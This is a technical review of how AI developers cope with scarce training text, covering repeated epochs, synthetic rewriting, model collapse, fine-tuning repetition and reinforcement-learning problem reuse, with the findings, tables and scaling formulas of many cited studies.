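Ni and colleagues found that their next-token models often kept improving on benchmarks after held-out loss had begun to rise, which complicates all comparisons based on that loss. One model, with 1 billion parameters, was trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. It became overconfident and gave lower probabilities to both right and wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. But the gap between them kept growing, so it chose the right answer more often.

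A developer who cares about such tasks might therefore train somewhat longer than the loss suggests. But benchmark scores also eventually fell in the runs with the most repetition.

### Masked inputs and sparse models

Randomly hiding tokens, as diffusion training does, can also improve a next-token model that already has strong weight decay. At each training step, Xu and colleagues gave the model two copies of every passage, one intact and one with up to half of its tokens hidden. The model predicted the next token in both copies, and errors on the altered copy counted 40% as much as errors on the intact one. The finished model works exactly like an ordinary next-token model.

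The loss fell by about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. Using their SoftQ formula, the team estimates that the improvement is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The method roughly doubles the compute per step, but the team had already tuned the number of epochs, so using the extra compute for ordinary training would probably not have helped. The method also lowered the loss on code at all five model sizes. The largest benchmark gain, from 45% to 55% on one set of yes-or-no questions, is less impressive than it looks because random guessing would score 50%.

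It is less clear whether sparse models, which use only some of their parameters at a time, learn more from repeated text. Ni and colleagues repeated 1 billion tokens 96 times and found that a sparse next-token model using 1 billion of its 8 billion parameters did worse than ordinary models with either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. This fits the earlier finding by Xue and colleagues that overfitting in mixture-of-experts models, a type of sparse model, depends on their total number of parameters.

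*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports the opposite from runs of up to 16 epochs on at most 2.6 billion unique tokens. Sparse training delayed the point at which repetition stopped helping, and the lowest loss on a fixed corpus came with about half of the parameters inactive. Its scaling formula also predicted results for models as large as 7.68 billion parameters, counted as if all were active. The conflict may come partly from the amount of repetition, since Ni and colleagues trained for 96 epochs. Their sparse model also had seven-eighths of its parameters inactive, well above the half that gave the lowest loss in *When Data Is Scarce*. A higher inactive share was best for saving compute, so a developer who is short of text should probably choose a less sparse model than one who is short of compute.

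## Can compute be turned into new training text?

Developers can use compute to have a model write new training text, called synthetic data. Training on a mixture of original and rewritten text has usually produced better models than training for extra epochs on the original alone. Synthetic data can present a fact in a more useful form, but it can't supply a fact missing from both the original text and the writing model. Several of the largest reported gains also depend on a writing model that had trained on far more text than the model it helped to train.

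### How developers make synthetic text

The simplest method is to ask a language model, called the generator, for text on a chosen topic. Cosmopedia, a public collection of such text, holds about 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the open model Mixtral. Most of the knowledge in these texts comes from the generator.

Many developers now start from an existing document instead. The generator can rephrase the document or reformat it, for example as a table, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. In one example from Yu and Xiong (2026), *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, the generator turned a sentence about the military origins of the Delphi method into a question and answer about where the method came from. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data-curation company DatologyAI, the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen2.5,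 Grok and GPT-5 have reported using rephrased text or benefiting from it.

A generator can also write a new document that is related to an existing one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, searched a corpus for pairs of similar documents, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. They trained a model to write one document in each pair from the other, then applied it to documents from the whole corpus. The model did more than paraphrase, and often wrote a different text around an idea from the original.

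### What rewriting can add

A generator trained only on the corpus can't add information about the world, because its output depends only on the corpus and chance. But it can make the existing information easier to learn. Suppose one page gives a novelist's year of birth and another gives her age when she published her first book. A generated page could include the year of publication, which a model would otherwise have to work out from the two pages. Varied wording also makes it harder for a model to lower its loss by memorising one sentence. Self-distillation also works without adding new facts.

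A generator can also introduce errors, and a rewritten web page has no answer key to check it against, unlike many problems used in reinforcement learning. When Yu and Xiong asked a 1-billion-parameter model to reformat web pages, an automatic judge rated only 35% of its outputs faithful to the source. After they trained the model with rewards for quality, faithfulness and usefulness as training text, the figure rose to 96%. This probably overstates the improvement, because the same judge supplied the faithfulness reward. The share of outputs that did well on a separate check, which tested whether the names in each output also appeared in the source, rose only from 62% to 76%.

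An outside generator can add facts that the corpus lacked, but it learned them using someone else's data and compute. Synthetic text also helps in other ways. In DatologyAI's experiments, simple summaries of web pages worked as well as Cosmopedia's textbooks and stories, which suggests that much of Cosmopedia's benefit came from packing more information into each token.

### Rewriting compared with repetition

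*Kimi K2* (2025), the model's technical report, describes how Moonshot compared the two. The team trained an early version of the model on wiki text in three ways, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rephrased versions | 1 each | 28.9% |

Training on ten rephrased versions raised the score by 5.2 points over repeating the original, while training on a single rephrased version repeated ten times raised it by 3.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than variety, perhaps clearer wording or facts that the generator added. Moonshot doesn't name the generator, so outsiders can't tell which. In tests on other large collections of factual text, the team rephrased each collection at most twice.

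Yang and colleagues removed this uncertainty by not using an outside model to write text. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, with 10 billion unique tokens available, and on 1 trillion tokens, with 50 billion unique tokens available. In both cases, adding synthetic text worked better than repeating the corpus 20 times. It also closed a substantial part of the gap to a model with access to 20 times as much unique text.

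Twenty epochs may have been too many for a fair comparison in the smaller test, which had only 3.3 unique tokens per parameter. In Chai and Xiong's runs, a model with 4 unique tokens per parameter did best after about 8 epochs. The larger test had about 17 unique tokens per parameter, so its repetition baseline was probably stronger.

Yu and Xiong studied smaller models with even less text, about 2 unique tokens per parameter. They trained one model on repeated text until its loss stopped improving. For another, they kept adding rephrased and reformatted versions, retraining the generator each time progress stalled so that it focused on what the model hadn't yet learned. A third model trained on as many tokens as the second, all of them new. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks:

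| Model size | Unique tokens | Repetition | With rewriting | New text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

By this measure, rewriting was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many new tokens as repetition. But the two larger models trained on rewritten text even beat those trained on new text, which suggests that the benchmarks favour synthetic text. Many of the benchmarks consist of questions and answers, a format the generator often produced. At 1.1 billion parameters, the model trained on rewritten text scored 45.9% on common-sense questions, against 40.6% for the model trained on new text. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored lower, at 49.2% against 52.6%.

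The generator in these runs was an outside model, OLMo2-1B-Instruct. When Yu and Xiong replaced it with their own 400-million-parameter model, the score was 49.8%, so about 86% of the gain over repetition remained. Outside models still supplied some of the rewards, and they used an existing collection of instructions to teach the generator to follow prompts. But the facts in the generated text came mainly from the small corpus.

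### A test that counts the cost of writing

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, ran the fairest comparison of rewriting with repetition so far, because they deducted the compute used for rewriting from the training budget. They started with 5 billion tokens of educational web text and trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they first trained a generator of the same size for one epoch on the same text. They then used 1,000 examples from a stronger model to teach the generator to rewrite. These examples totalled only about 7 million tokens, so they could add little outside knowledge.

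If N is the size of the trained model, G the size of the generator and s the share of the D training tokens that are rewritten, the total compute is

$$C \approx 6ND + 4GsD$$

The generator uses about 2G operations to read each token of the original and another 2G to write each new one. If the generator is as large as the trained model (G = N), a rewritten token takes 10N operations to produce and train on, while a repeated token takes 6N. For rewriting to match repetition at equal compute, each rewritten token therefore has to be worth two-thirds more than a repeated one.

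It did better than that. On Paloma, a collection of 16 kinds of text, models trained only on the original got worse after about three epochs' worth of compute. At every model size, the best mixture reached a lower loss than the best run on the original alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose with compute. The last two columns are calculated from the cost formula:

| Compute, in epochs over the original | Best rewritten share | Passes over the original | Rewritten versions per document |
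|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 24 | 71% | 4.7 | 11.6 |

With eight times the compute, the best model made only about twice as many passes over the original text, and most of the extra compute went into rewritten versions. The limit of about five passes is close to the number of epochs for which repeated text stays nearly as useful as new text. Mixing in rewritten text was better at every budget on mathematics and code, but on general questions and answers the original text alone was better up to six epochs' worth of compute.

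The advantage could be smaller than it appears, for two reasons. First, the budget leaves out the generator's training, which adds one more epoch's worth of compute. Second, the models trained only on the original text began to get worse early. The smallest of them had 9 unique tokens per parameter, yet in Chai and Xiong's runs a model with about 8 improved for 15 epochs. Tests on different kinds of text could explain this, but so could weaker safeguards against overfitting.

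### How much of the text should be synthetic?

Some rephrased text can help even when new text is plentiful. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a Meta study of more than 1,000 models, compared web text with rephrased text, generated textbooks and mixtures of these. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than on web text. A mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text reached the same held-out loss 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. Textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss on many subjects, especially with small budgets. The best share of rephrased text settled at about 30%.

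Roberts and colleagues explain why a mixture works best. In their scaling law, the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and tokens depends on the rewritten share:

$$E(s) = E_0 - \lambda_n \log\left(1 - s + \rho_n s\right) - \lambda_r \log\left(s + \rho_r(1 - s)\right)$$

The first logarithm measures how well the mixture covers patterns typical of natural text. The originals contain all of these patterns, but the rewritten text keeps only a fraction ρₙ of them. The second logarithm measures coverage of patterns typical of rewritten text, and the originals contain a fraction ρᵣ of those. Adding rewritten text therefore improves the second kind of coverage and reduces the first. The constants λₙ and λᵣ reflect how much each kind matters for the text the model will be tested on.

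The team fitted this law to small runs on plentiful text, again counting the compute for rewriting. The estimated best share for Paloma rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. They checked the prediction by training models with 22 billion parameters at the higher budget, and 32% was the best of the four shares they tried. The 30% rule applies to general text but not to every skill, since the best share levelled off at 77% for questions and answers and reached 100% for mathematics and code.

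DatologyAI reports some of the largest gains from synthetic text. For each of several synthetic collections, it trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens, 40% of them synthetic and the rest from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. These are average scores on 14 benchmarks:

| Synthetic part of the training text | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.5% |
| Questions and answers made from RedPajama | 55.3% |
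| Cosmopedia | 55.8% |
| Nemotron-Synth, made from selected high-quality pages | 58.8% |
| BeyondWeb, also made from selected high-quality pages | 60.8% |

Rewriting RedPajama gained only 1.8 points. BeyondWeb gained 7.3, but it started from better pages, so part of its advantage comes from choosing text rather than rewriting it. The headline result, that an 8-billion-parameter model trained 7.7 times faster with BeyondWeb than with RedPajama, has the same problem and also leaves out the compute used to generate the text. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in these results, although it also reports that simple methods can fail. When text was scarce, having a model continue existing web pages worked little better than repeating them.

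### Does rewriting stop helping larger models?

Qin and colleagues found that paraphrasing loses its value quickly as models grow. They used the effective-data formula for both repeats and paraphrases, with a separate ceiling for each. The ceiling is the amount of new text, in multiples of the original corpus, that unlimited repeats or paraphrases could replace. The ceilings below are calculated from their fit for 20 unique tokens per parameter.

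| Model size | Repetition | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 19 | 95 |
| 100 million | 8 | 7 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 |

The figure of 95 is far beyond what they tested, which was at most 16 paraphrases of each document. They also extrapolate that paraphrasing becomes ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

The 22-billion-parameter model by Roberts and colleagues seems to contradict this. With 32% rewritten text, its average loss on Paloma was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for a model trained only on natural text. But the improvement was very uneven:

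| Test text | Natural text only | 32% rewritten | The generator itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Reddit | 1.089 | 1.022 | 1.001 |
| Computer code | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |

A third of the improvement in the average came from code. The generator, SmolLM2-1.7B, had trained on large collections of code, while the educational web pages contained little of it. Rewriting made almost no difference on ordinary web text, which is closer to what Qin and colleagues predict. They tested their models on the same kind of text they trained them on, so they would have missed most of the gain on code and forum posts.

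The runs with same-size generators are harder to reconcile with Qin and colleagues' forecast, because rewriting still helped at 3 billion parameters. But those models combined rewriting with repetition, while Qin and colleagues tested each separately. Paraphrases can be less useful than repeats and still improve a model once repetition has stopped helping.

The table also shows that a model can become better than its generator. The 22-billion-parameter model did better than SmolLM2 on 10 of the 16 kinds of text. It did worse on code, where it depended most on information from the generator.

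### Who paid for the knowledge?

Training SmolLM2 took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, 11 times as much as training the model that learned from its rewrites. Roberts and colleagues count the compute for rewriting but not this earlier training. A developer who can download such a generator doesn't have to repeat that training, and can use the generator for many models. But a developer trying to build a model better than any existing one has no stronger generator to rely on.

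| Study | Generator | Stronger than the trained model? | Generation compute counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2* | Not named | Unknown | No |
| *BeyondWeb* | Outside models | Probably, for the smaller models | No |
| *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* | Outside model with 7 billion parameters | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Trained on the same corpus | No | No |
| Qin and colleagues | SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | Yes | No |
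| Yu and Xiong, main runs | OLMo2-1B-Instruct | Yes, at least for the smallest model | Reported separately |
| Yu and Xiong, own generator | Trained on the same corpus, with outside rewards | No | Not for this run |
| Roberts and colleagues, plentiful text | SmolLM2-1.7B | Yes, by training compute | Yes, except its training |
| Roberts and colleagues, scarce text | Same size and same corpus | No | Yes, except its training |

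The generator doesn't have to be large. DatologyAI found that increasing its size from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters helped only slightly, and the Meta study found no consistent benefit beyond about 8 billion. A generator's quality as a model also didn't predict how useful its text would be.

Generating text takes little compute if the generator is small. By the compute formula, rewriting all 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3-70B's corpus once with a 1.7-billion-parameter generator would take about 10²³ FLOP, or 1.6% of the compute used to train the model. A 70-billion-parameter generator would take two-thirds of the training compute. These figures assume the generator runs efficiently in large batches, and they exclude the compute needed to train on the new text.

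In Yu and Xiong's runs, generating text and training the generator took 27% of all processor time for the 400-million-parameter model and 19% for the 1.1-billion-parameter one. Training for longer on the extra text added more time than that. Based on their reported hours, the whole process took about 6 times as long as repetition for the smaller model and 1.8 times as long for the larger one. Repetition had stopped helping by then, so using the same time for more epochs would have gained nothing.

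### Would models trained on model output get worse?

Model collapse is the loss of quality that can occur when each model trains on the output of the one before. Yu and Xiong cite Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who argued that this process gradually erases rare material. Suppose a fact appears once, on average, in a corpus of a given size. A generator that reproduces the right frequencies will leave the fact out of a new corpus of that size about 37% of the time. A model that trains only on that new corpus cannot recover the missing fact, and the next generation loses more facts.

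Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that models avoid collapse if developers keep the real data and add synthetic data to it. To see why in another simple case, suppose each model estimates a single average from a fixed number of examples, then generates the same number of examples for its successor. If each successor uses only the latest examples, the expected squared error is ten times as large for the tenth model as for the first. If it uses all the examples so far, including the real ones, each generation adds less error than the last, and the total stays below 1.65 times the first model's error. Synthetic data never improve the estimate in this example either. They can help a language model only because, unlike an estimate of an average, it can benefit from clearer wording and worked-out inferences.

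Developers' current practice is much closer to the second case. They mix synthetic text with real text, and they usually write it from human documents rather than from the output of an earlier round. Yu and Xiong grouped documents by meaning and found that 99% of the texts from their trained generator fell in the same group as their source document, compared with 42% for the untrained one. The new text was still somewhat more predictable than the originals, so it had lost some variety. The average score was 50.3% when they kept synthetic text from earlier rounds and 49.3% when they used only the latest round.

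Collapse could become a greater risk if developers stopped keeping older human text and relied on new web pages, many of which now contain AI writing. Developers can guard against this by archiving pages with their collection dates. Roberts and colleagues, for example, used only pages collected before 2023 as their natural text.

### How much missing text can rewriting replace?

The best numerical estimate without a stronger generator comes from Yu and Xiong's 400-million-parameter model. With its own generator, the model reached a benchmark score that would otherwise have required 32 billion new tokens, 4.8 times the value they measured for repetition. If the largest models gained as much, this would cover about 21 months of growth in training datasets at a rate of 2.4-fold a year.

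The gain from rewriting would probably be smaller for leading developers. The benchmarks favoured question-and-answer text, and the model had only 2 unique tokens per parameter, so repetition was a weak alternative. Leading developers have far more text per parameter and choose it more carefully. When Roberts and colleagues started from DCLM, another filtered web collection, rewriting still helped but by less, which they interpret as a sign that better source text leaves less to gain. Careful tuning may also shrink the gain. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay as well as the learning rate, and at 20 unique tokens per parameter they found paraphrasing less useful than repetition for their larger models.

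## Do the same limits hold in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

Training data can usefully be repeated many more times after pretraining than during it. In one set of experiments, models did better after 8 to 32 epochs on a small set of worked solutions than after one epoch on a much larger set. In another, models trained by attempting the same mathematics problems up to 25 times did not do significantly worse than models given new problems. Much of the benefit seems to come from abilities the model gained in pretraining, so the results vary a lot between models.

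Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns by next-token prediction, but on a small set of examples such as questions with worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training program makes successful attempts more likely. Web text is of little use for either, so the developer needs good solutions, problems with known answers, and environments, which are software set-ups where a model can act and a program can score the result. A code project with automatic tests is a typical example.

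### How much compute goes into post-training?

The newsletter Signal to Noise quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in January 2025 that all developers were still spending little on reinforcement learning. According to *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has since scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and post-training took more compute than pretraining had. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL" on top of an open model.

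These are a company's own figures for specialised coding models, and the 85% includes training other than reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* reports the opposite balance. Pretraining used most of the chip time, and post-training took about nine days. The evidence for OpenAI is only indirect. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, so 18 months of progress came from post-training. If so, post-training would be very important, but its share of the compute would still be unknown.

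Reinforcement learning's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or chip time. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of the time generating text. At the midpoints of these ranges, an operation takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. A developer that split its FLOP equally between the two would therefore spend two-thirds of its chip time on reinforcement learning.

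### Many epochs on a few worked solutions

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested repetition by fine-tuning models on long worked solutions written by other models. They gave every model 51,200 updates, with one solution per update, and varied the number of distinct solutions. They scored each model by its average percentage of correct answers on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

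| Epochs | Different solutions | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

The pretraining formulas would predict very poor results here. Each solution had at most 10,000 tokens, so 1,600 of them contain at most 16 million. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 epochs give a z (extra epochs times parameters per unique token) of more than 13,000. In the pretraining runs by Muennighoff and colleagues, models were already much worse at a z of 95. But a fine-tuned model starts with what it learned from trillions of other tokens, so its z isn't comparable to that of a model trained from scratch.

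A large part of the gain came from models learning to finish their answers. Models trained for one epoch completed only 24% of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, while those trained for 32 epochs completed about 89%. After one epoch, Olmo3-7B scored 11.5% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options. The score evidently understates the model's ability because unfinished answers lowered it.

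New solutions were still useful once the model trained for enough epochs. In a second experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on mathematics solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter model. Going from 400 solutions to 1,600 raised the average score from 26.1% to 35.5%. With solutions written by a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the same increase raised the score only from 20.6% to 20.8%. So a developer with plenty of good solutions should probably use all of them and repeat them several times.

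Olmo3-7B forgot less of its general knowledge, as measured by MMLU exam questions, after many epochs on 200 solutions than after the same number of updates on new ones.

Held-out loss rose with more epochs even while scores improved, as Ni and colleagues had seen in pretraining. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones. After 16 epochs, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, and the one trained on correct solutions scored 37.3%. The team suggests that the wrong solutions may come from harder problems and that fine-tuning may bring out existing abilities more than it adds new ones, but they don't claim to have found the cause.

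They recommend stopping once the model predicts nearly every token of its training solutions correctly. This works well for Olmo3-7B, whose scores level off at that point. But Qwen3-4B scored highest when it predicted 96% of the tokens correctly, and its score had fallen by the time it reached 99.9%, so it is safer to check benchmark scores during training.

### Mixing pretraining text into fine-tuning

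Developers sometimes mix ordinary web text into fine-tuning to keep a model from forgetting its general skills. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that this replay can also make the model better at the target subject. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens in total, including 4 million distinct tokens from the target subject. They repeated the target text but used new web text throughout.

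The experiments used two training methods. In ordinary fine-tuning, the learning rate falls during pretraining and then restarts for the target text. In mid-training, one learning-rate schedule covers both stages, with a sharp drop over the last 10% of the run. The gains below are in data efficiency, compared with the same method without replay.

| Target text | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in mid-training | Mid-training, with some target text moved earlier |
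|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Changing the schedule helped even more than replay. Without any replay, mid-training was 2.8 to 9.9 times as data-efficient as ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who starts from someone else's finished model usually can't change the schedule, but can still add replay. If a share ρ of the fine-tuning steps goes to web text, fine-tuning takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps. A share of one half doubles the number of steps, which is practical when there is little target text.

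Replay helped most when the model hadn't seen the target text during pretraining. When Kotha and Liang moved three-quarters of the code into the earlier stage, replay no longer helped. But code, the subject furthest from the web text, gained least in the table, so unfamiliar subjects don't always gain most.

Replay also helped larger models, raising the accuracy of 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models by up to 4.5% on web navigation and by 2% on Basque common-sense questions. The second experiment used 200 million tokens of Basque, so replay could help with small languages, which have the least text.

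Kotha and Liang, who judged their small models by loss, also found that held-out loss rises if the target text is repeated too often. The success of 32 epochs on worked solutions doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Kopiczko and colleagues counted correct answers, which increased as the loss got worse.

### Why reusing a problem differs from rereading a text

A second epoch of pretraining shows the model exactly the same tokens. When reinforcement learning repeats a problem with the same answer, the model writes a new attempt and learns from that attempt. It can find a better method on the tenth try, or learn from a mistake it hadn't made before.

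A common procedure, GRPO, has the model write a group of attempts at each problem. A program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weight of attempt i in the update is

$$w_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

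If all eight attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from comparing them. A problem therefore stops providing a training signal when the model always solves it. With a 95% success rate, two-thirds of groups of eight contain only right answers. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) reports that 443 more problems stopped providing a signal within 80 training steps. Its method adds constructed wrong attempts so that solved problems provide a signal again. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 22% to 33% over the same steps.

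Problems that are too hard for a model can become useful for training if the developer uses more compute on each. In *CoScale-RL* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters initially solved one problem about 2% of the time. At that rate, a group of eight attempts would contain no right answer 85% of the time. The experiment used groups of 512, which contain about ten right answers on average. Training on that one problem raised the success rate to over 80%.

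A model's attempts also become more alike as training continues. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) sorted a model's attempts at 50 training problems by their logical structure and found that, for most problems, the attempts ended up following only two to four patterns. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) shows that this loss of variety can limit the benefit of further training. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for 20 epochs on a standard set of mathematics problems, its accuracy on new problems stopped rising at about 72% after epoch 5, while its success on the training problems kept climbing, from 69% to 77%. On harder tests, the later epochs reduced the chance that at least one of many attempts would be right.

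### How few problems are enough?

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single problem. The share of MATH500 test questions it answered correctly rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as after training on 1,209 problems. One of the most useful problems asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, and the model could already do nearly all of it before this training.

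The model made 1,024 attempts at the problem in every step. Before step 100, it was already solving the problem almost every time, yet its test scores kept improving. Clear overfitting appeared only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts. By then its solutions to the training problem contained multilingual gibberish, but it still answered test questions normally.

Most of the 38-point gain didn't require learning any mathematics. When the team rewarded the model for giving any answer in a readable format, right or wrong, its MATH500 score rose by about 29 points. Rewarding correct answers to the sail problem added another 7.4 points. The untrained model had evidently lost many points because the marking program couldn't find its answers.

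Other models show more clearly when additional problems matter. These are average percentages on six mathematics tests, with the sail problem as the single problem:

| Model | Before | 1 problem | 4 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
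| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 49.1 |

The last model is probably the best guide to current practice, because it had already learned to write long solutions. When trained on one problem, it got worse after about 100 steps, and it gained noticeably more from training on the full set.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on randomly drawn sets of 8 to 2,048 problems. The size of the set hardly mattered for Qwen models on mathematics and science. With eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving on its training problems for about 300 steps and gained 30 points on MATH500. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters stopped improving after 55 steps and gained 11 points. The Llama models needed at least 512 problems for substantial gains.

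The Llama models had often learned the right answers without sound reasoning. Generating new attempts at a problem doesn't prevent memorisation if the model can learn which answer earns the reward. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the Llama and Qwen models to earlier training, as Qwen2.5-Math had seen an extra trillion tokens of mathematics. After more pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuning on worked reasoning, a Llama model could also learn from few problems. A shortage of problems therefore matters much less for a model with the right pretraining, but that pretraining needs a lot of text.

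Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested reuse most directly in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They replaced new mathematics problems with repeats while keeping the total number processed the same. Using each problem up to 25 times caused no significant loss in test performance, but using it 100 times led to clear overfitting. This is compatible with the plateau after five epochs in the diversity study, because a model that stops improving on a fixed set might not have done much better with the same amount of training on new problems.

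They also measured how quickly models of different sizes learn. If L is the share of test problems a model gets wrong and X is the number of training problems, their results roughly follow

$$L \propto X^{-k(N)}, \qquad k(N) = \frac{k_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

A larger k means the model learns more from the same problems. k rises with model size but can't exceed k_max, and most of the improvement comes below 32 billion parameters. The same formula also fitted Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. A developer with few training problems can therefore gain by training a larger model, though the gains shrink as the model grows.

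### Are good environments the next shortage?

It is unknown whether the supply of environments limits the largest training runs. Epoch AI argues that post-training is hard to scale partly because it needs a lot of high-quality data, which takes time to design and collect. The experiments on reuse can't settle this because they mostly use short mathematics problems. Success in reusing each problem 25 times doesn't show how many times a model can usefully repeat a software task that takes hours.

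Developers can also make new problems automatically. The hard problem in *CoScale-RL* concerns a polygon with 24 sides. The researchers wrote a program that solves it for 26 to 40 sides, which gave them eight more problems with correct answers. Cursor uses earlier versions of its model to set up and check new coding environments. Such methods work best where a program can verify the result, but they may produce many variants of a task without adding much variety.

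The value of any environment also depends on how well training in it transfers to other tasks, and the evidence on this conflicts. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics hardly helped with code or science and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. But *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. Rahman and colleagues raised a Qwen model's MATH500 score by 21 points by training it on eight graph puzzles. Some of that gain could again come from better formatting, which alone accounted for 29 points in a smaller model of the same family.

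All these tests have answers that a program can check, so they don't show whether the gains extend to tasks such as choosing a research question or giving legal advice, where even experts may disagree about what a good answer is. If the gains don't extend to such tasks, developers would need reliable ways to score the work before they could use more compute to improve models' performance on it.

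## Does a data limit break the link between compute and capability?

A limit on text weakens the link between training compute and capability, but more compute still helps as long as developers can use it to train larger models, repeat data, generate text or run reinforcement learning. Public evidence doesn't show whether the largest developers have reached such a limit. Capability has risen steadily since 2024, but that could happen either because text is plentiful or because better methods are making up for a shortage.

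### What a fitted line measures

A simple way to forecast AI progress is to plot the scores of past models against their training compute and fit a line:

$$S = a + b\,\log_{10} C$$

S is the score and b is the gain from ten times the compute. In most of the past data, the amount of training text grew with compute. Suppose a model ten times larger scores p points higher, and ten times as much new text adds q points. A developer with ten times the compute makes both about three times larger, so the score rises by (p + q)/2. The regression's estimate of b includes this whole gain, and it can't be split into p and q because model size and text grew together.

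When text stops growing and the developer makes only one pass over it, all the extra compute goes into a larger model, and ten times the compute adds p points. The slope can therefore change even if the supply of chips and the rules about them stay the same. The change is small at first and grows as the model gets larger relative to its text.

The table shows how far a line fitted before the data limit would mispredict loss beyond it, using the corrected Chinchilla constants. It starts at the compute-optimal point where text runs out and sets the reducible loss there to 100. The last column gives the compute at which the fitted line predicts the loss the developer actually gets.

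| Compute, relative to the limit | Reducible loss on the old line | Reducible loss with fixed text, one pass | Equivalent compute on the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 66 | 72 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 44 | 59 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 53 | 34 |
| No limit | 0 | 49 | 56 |

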